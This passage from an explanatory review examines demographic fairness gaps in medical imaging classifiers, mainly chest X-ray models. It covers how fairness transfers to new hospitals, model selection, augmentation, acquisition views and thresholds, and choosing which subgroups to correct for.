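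| NIH | Bethesda, US | 112,120 | No |
| SIIM | Bethesda, US | 11,582 | No |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | No |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | No |

The populations differ considerably in race and age. Black patients account for 15.6% of MIMIC images and 5.4% of CheXpert images, and more than a fifth of VinDr images show children. Among the external collections, only CheXpert records race, so all the study's findings about race at new sites come from one hospital.

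Each model had one of four tasks: detecting pneumothorax, detecting effusion, detecting an enlarged heart, or predicting "no finding". A false positive for "no finding" means underdiagnosis. The researchers compared the oldest adults (80 to 100) with the youngest (18 to 40), Black with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men. They trained a model for every combination of the four tasks, four patient attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts, for a total of 3,456 models.

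With standard training, the gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points. To measure how much demographic information each model encoded, the team froze its encoder and trained a simple classifier to predict the attribute from the features. Models that encoded more of it had larger fairness gaps:

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
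| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are much stronger than the 0.22 that Brown and colleagues found for effusion and age. But they do not prove that the models used the information, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because a training setting could affect both the encoding and the gap. Differences in how common the disease is do not fully explain the gaps, since some shrank but significant ones remained when the team balanced the test set for age, race and disease.

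The gaps varied with the type of image. They were below 2 points in skin images, but in retinal photographs, the gap in missed retinopathy between patients aged 60 to 80 and those aged 18 to 40 was 43 points.

### What correction achieved at home

The team compared standard training with resampling, Group DRO, two forms of adversarial training and a general method that averages a network's weights over the course of training. On MIMIC images, standard models for an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest adults. Group DRO and DANN, the simpler adversarial method, could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. The pattern was the same for the AUROC of the worst-off group, which is evidence against levelling down, at least in how well the models ranked patients.

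For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, with correlations between the two gaps of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. Average precision and F1 score, two measures of accuracy, also got worse as the error-rate gap narrowed.

The conflict with calibration is partly unavoidable. Suppose a disease affects 10% of one group and 30% of another. In both groups, a model detects 80% of sick patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. A positive result means a 31% chance of disease in the first group and a 63% chance in the second. A doctor who interprets a positive result the same way in both groups will overestimate the risk in one or underestimate it in the other.

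### What happened to the gaps at new sites

The models with the highest AUROC on MIMIC also tended to have the highest AUROC on the external images, but fairness did not carry over reliably. For effusion and age, the correlation between the fairness gap on MIMIC and the gap on the external images was 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that were fairest on MIMIC tended to be less fair on the external images. Of 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three more had only a weak positive one.

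Yang and colleagues explain the change by splitting the external gap into parts:

gap at new site = gap at home + change in group 1's error − change in group 2's error

One model was trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding". On CheXpert images, the rate at which it wrongly declared sick patients healthy differed by only 0.1 percentage points between women and men. On MIMIC images, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points. Closing the gap on CheXpert would have made almost no difference to the gap on MIMIC.

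### Choosing a model before deployment

A developer usually has to choose a model without seeing data from the next hospital. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight rules for choosing one using only home data. They first kept only the models whose overall AUROC was close to that of the best standard model, which was essential because a network that had learned nothing would also encode very little about age or race. They then applied each rule in 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute, and compared the chosen model with the one that was fairest there.

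Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the demographic attribute led to smaller fairness gaps at new sites, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original site. Among the training methods, DANN, which removes this information directly, had the smallest average gap at new sites.

This may be because a small gap between groups where the model was trained can come from two errors that cancel out. Suppose disease is harder to see in older patients, and a model compensates by raising the score of anyone who looks old. It might miss disease equally often in old and young patients where it was trained, but the adjustment would be wrong at a hospital where older patients are healthier. A model with less information about age is less able to make this adjustment.

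The published P-values overstate how certain the advantage is. One of them is about 10⁻⁹⁴, which a rank test on 42 combinations could not produce, so the test must have compared the 1,000 bootstrap resamples. The researchers chose that number, and it does not reflect how many hospitals they tested. The 42 combinations also share datasets and models, so they are not independent. The rule is a sensible way to choose between models of similar accuracy, but it does not guarantee that the chosen model is fair.

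A hospital still has to test the chosen model on its own patients. Yang and colleagues set the decision threshold separately for each dataset, so a hospital would need labelled local images to do the same. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to train models on their own data if they have enough.

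Starting from a foundation model does not avoid the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one such model underdiagnosed women, younger patients and Black patients across five chest X-ray datasets. Its gaps between demographic groups were consistently larger than those of board-certified radiologists.

### Distorting or cropping the images

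Developers can also try to hide demographic information before it reaches the network. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, did this with image augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. They rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and applied a fisheye effect. The method requires no demographic labels. Using 194,359 images from MIMIC-CXR, they trained one set of networks to identify demographic groups and another to detect ten findings.

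| Attribute | AUROC for identifying groups, original images | AUROC for identifying groups, distorted images | Error-rate gap, standard training | Error-rate gap, trained on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.94–0.95 | 0.71–0.83 | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| Age | 0.80–0.97 | 0.58–0.84 | 0.208 | 0.179 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.027 | 0.021 |

The distortions made race and age much harder to identify, while the average AUROC for the ten findings fell only from 0.744 to 0.724. But the fairness gaps shrank little in absolute terms, and the confidence intervals before and after overlap heavily. The gap in AUROC between age groups grew from 0.114 to 0.125. In relative terms, the error-rate gap shrank most for sex, which the distortions had barely hidden, so hiding demographics may not have caused the gaps to narrow.

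The effect was larger for detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, where the error-rate gap between age groups fell from 0.273 to 0.128, although the test set had only 243 scans. A hospital can also apply the method without retraining the model, by distorting each new image in 12 ways and averaging the predictions. For chest X-rays, this lowered the error-rate gap between racial groups to 0.047 but increased the gap in precision.

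Wang and colleagues used CheXpert for external validation and again found that models trained on distorted images encoded less demographic information. This result supports the first step of their argument, but a model can encode less about race without having a smaller gap between racial groups.

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) tested both steps on images from a second hospital. The study adjusted the contrast of the images, cropped them to the lungs or masked everything outside the lungs, then trained models on MIMIC images and tested them on CheXpert.

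| Preparation | Diagnosis, CheXpert (AUROC) | Race identification, CheXpert (AUROC) | Racial gap in AUROC, MIMIC | Racial gap in AUROC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.742 | 0.623 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| Contrast adjusted | Similar | Similar | 0.028 | 0.071 |
| Lungs cropped | Similar | 0.593 | 0.035 | 0.068 |
| Lungs masked | 0.696 | 0.566 | 0.032 | 0.079 |

Masking removed the most information about race, but it made diagnosis worse and left the racial gap at the new hospital unchanged. Cropping narrowed the gap slightly, with little change in accuracy. However the images were prepared, the gap was at least about twice as large at the new hospital as at the original one.

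### Acquisition settings and thresholds

Some apparent effects of race may come from how hospitals take the images. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, an analysis of 112,104 NIH X-rays, found that front-to-back images had higher odds of several recorded abnormalities, and more than three times the odds of consolidation. Hospitals use this view more often for sicker patients, so the view itself may not be the cause. But if a model scores these images higher, and one group has them more often, a single threshold will create a gap between groups.

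Suppose a model detects 90% of disease on front-to-back images and 60% on the standard view. If 70% of the sick patients in group A are imaged front to back, the model detects disease in 81% of them. If only 30% of the sick patients in group B are imaged that way, it detects disease in 69%. The gap is 12 points, although the model treats patients with the same view identically. With a separate threshold for each view, both set to detect 80% of disease, the gap disappears without anyone needing to know the patient's race.

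According to Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotter (2024) used this approach and reduced a gap in underdiagnosis between racial groups. Their own results suggest that the X-ray view is only part of the explanation. They tested 117 chest X-ray models built on nine public encoders. When they compared patients only within the same hospital and view, 102 models still had significantly different false-alarm rates between racial groups.

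Lotfinia and colleagues also asked whether the models ranked patients less well in some groups or only gave some groups higher scores. When they pooled the hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUROC, but none did within MIMIC or CheXpert alone. The pooled figure therefore partly reflected differences between hospitals, since most Asian patients came from CheXpert and all Hispanic patients from MIMIC.

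False-alarm rates did differ between patient groups within hospitals. In MIMIC, the difference was significant in 107 models, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 healthy images in the group with the most. In CheXpert, it was significant in 54 models, with a median of 6. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases, as expected if the models gave it lower scores overall. The pattern persisted in encoders the team trained on racially balanced data.

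Developers should therefore check the threshold for each group before retraining a model to close a gap, because retraining may be unnecessary if the model already ranks patients equally well across groups. However, setting different thresholds by race would require a hospital to use race explicitly, and the study did not test such a correction. The study could also have missed moderate differences in ranking, because the difference had to be about 0.08 AUROC to reach significance for the median model in MIMIC. Age is an exception, since 64 of the 117 models ranked patients significantly less well in some age groups than in others, even within hospitals.

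### The case against removing demographic information

Methods that remove group information from a model's features, such as adversarial training, are called *fair representation learning*. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that these methods often lower accuracy without helping anyone. As described earlier, they prove that removing this information cannot be both effective and harmless when the test data resemble the training data. Many published comparisons test on such data, which may explain why standard training so often performs best.

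The researchers tested the argument with 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. On ordinary test sets, adversarial removal lowered accuracy or left it about the same in both groups, for every combination of dataset and attribute. They then planted a bias in one group's training data by changing how common the disease was, how the images looked or how accurate the labels were, and tested on data without that bias.

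Removal worked only when the group was easy to identify. Even then, it helped the disadvantaged group only when the images looked different. It brought little benefit when the disease was more common in one group, although this is the classic cause of demographic shortcuts.

This objection rests on a proof that an ideal model must lose some performance on data like its training data. The proof does not establish how much, and Yang and colleagues found that the loss in AUROC could be small. Race and age are also easy to identify in chest X-rays, and in experiments by Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, removal worked best when the attribute was easy to identify. The proof also does not apply when the new hospital's data differ from the training data, and in that setting Yang and colleagues found an advantage for models that encode less demographic information.

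These replies do not fully answer the objection, because Yang and colleagues chose models by the size of the gap, and a gap can shrink through levelling down. The models they chose from kept satisfactory overall accuracy at new sites, so severe levelling down is unlikely, but that does not show that the worst-off patients got better diagnoses. The researchers also warn about levelling down. When an attribute directly causes the disease, they recommend matching the model's reliance on it to its true effect instead of removing it.

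### Which groups to correct for

The group with the worst results is not always the right one to correct for. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better in one sex. Rebalancing the training data by sex did not help, and neither did altering the parts of the image that differ between men and women. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires were not equally common in men and women. When researchers balanced the test images for these devices, the model performed equally well in both sexes.

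Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation with CheXpert images. The task was to detect effusion, and the shortcut was a pacemaker, which pointed to the right diagnosis in 95% of cases in one sex and 80% in the other. They built three similar datasets from handwritten digits, photographs of faces and online comments. They then applied four correction methods, each with many different choices of groups, and tested on data without the shortcut. These are the average results for Group DRO and resampling, with the X-ray attributes as examples:

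| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy in the worse-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Attribute with the visible gap (sex) | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Shortcut and diagnosis (pacemaker, effusion) | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Both attributes and diagnosis | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Correcting for sex did no more to close the gap between the sexes than correcting for random groups. Correcting for the pacemaker halved the gap by improving results for the worse-off group. Across all datasets and methods, correcting for the attribute with the visible gap lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments.

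After balancing by sex, the presence or absence of a pacemaker still predicts the right diagnosis in 87.5% of cases overall, so it is as useful to the model as before. Balancing pacemakers against effusion lowers that figure to 50% overall, but it would still be 73% in one sex and 36% in the other. Only balancing all eight combinations of sex, pacemaker and effusion brings it to 50% in both sexes.

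This result is consistent with the advantage that Yang and colleagues found for removing demographic information. That correction can work if the model uses age or race itself as the shortcut, but it is likely to fail if the shortcut is a device that one group has more often. A developer who finds a gap between men and women should therefore audit devices, views and scanners within each sex before choosing a correction. Alloula and colleagues advise against any correction if nobody knows whether the recorded attributes are related to the problem.

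The labels for the true shortcut do not have to be perfect. Results for Group DRO and resampling declined once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but remained better than with standard training. Dividing the groups more finely than necessary did not worsen results. But the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves, so they knew which groups to use.

Collecting more data from the worse-off group does not reliably replace this analysis. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) added intensive-care records from other sources to the training data and found that this could help or harm particular groups. Many intuitive rules for choosing the extra data were unreliable, and combining new data with recalibration worked best.

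If a hospital has not recorded the relevant groups, a model can estimate them, but the estimates also have to be accurate at the new site. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) compared two versions of such a method on retinal images. The simpler version did slightly better on images like those in its training data. On images from handheld cameras, the fuller version had a balanced accuracy of 69.1%, compared with 66.8% for the simpler one, but this difference is smaller than the reported uncertainty of either score.
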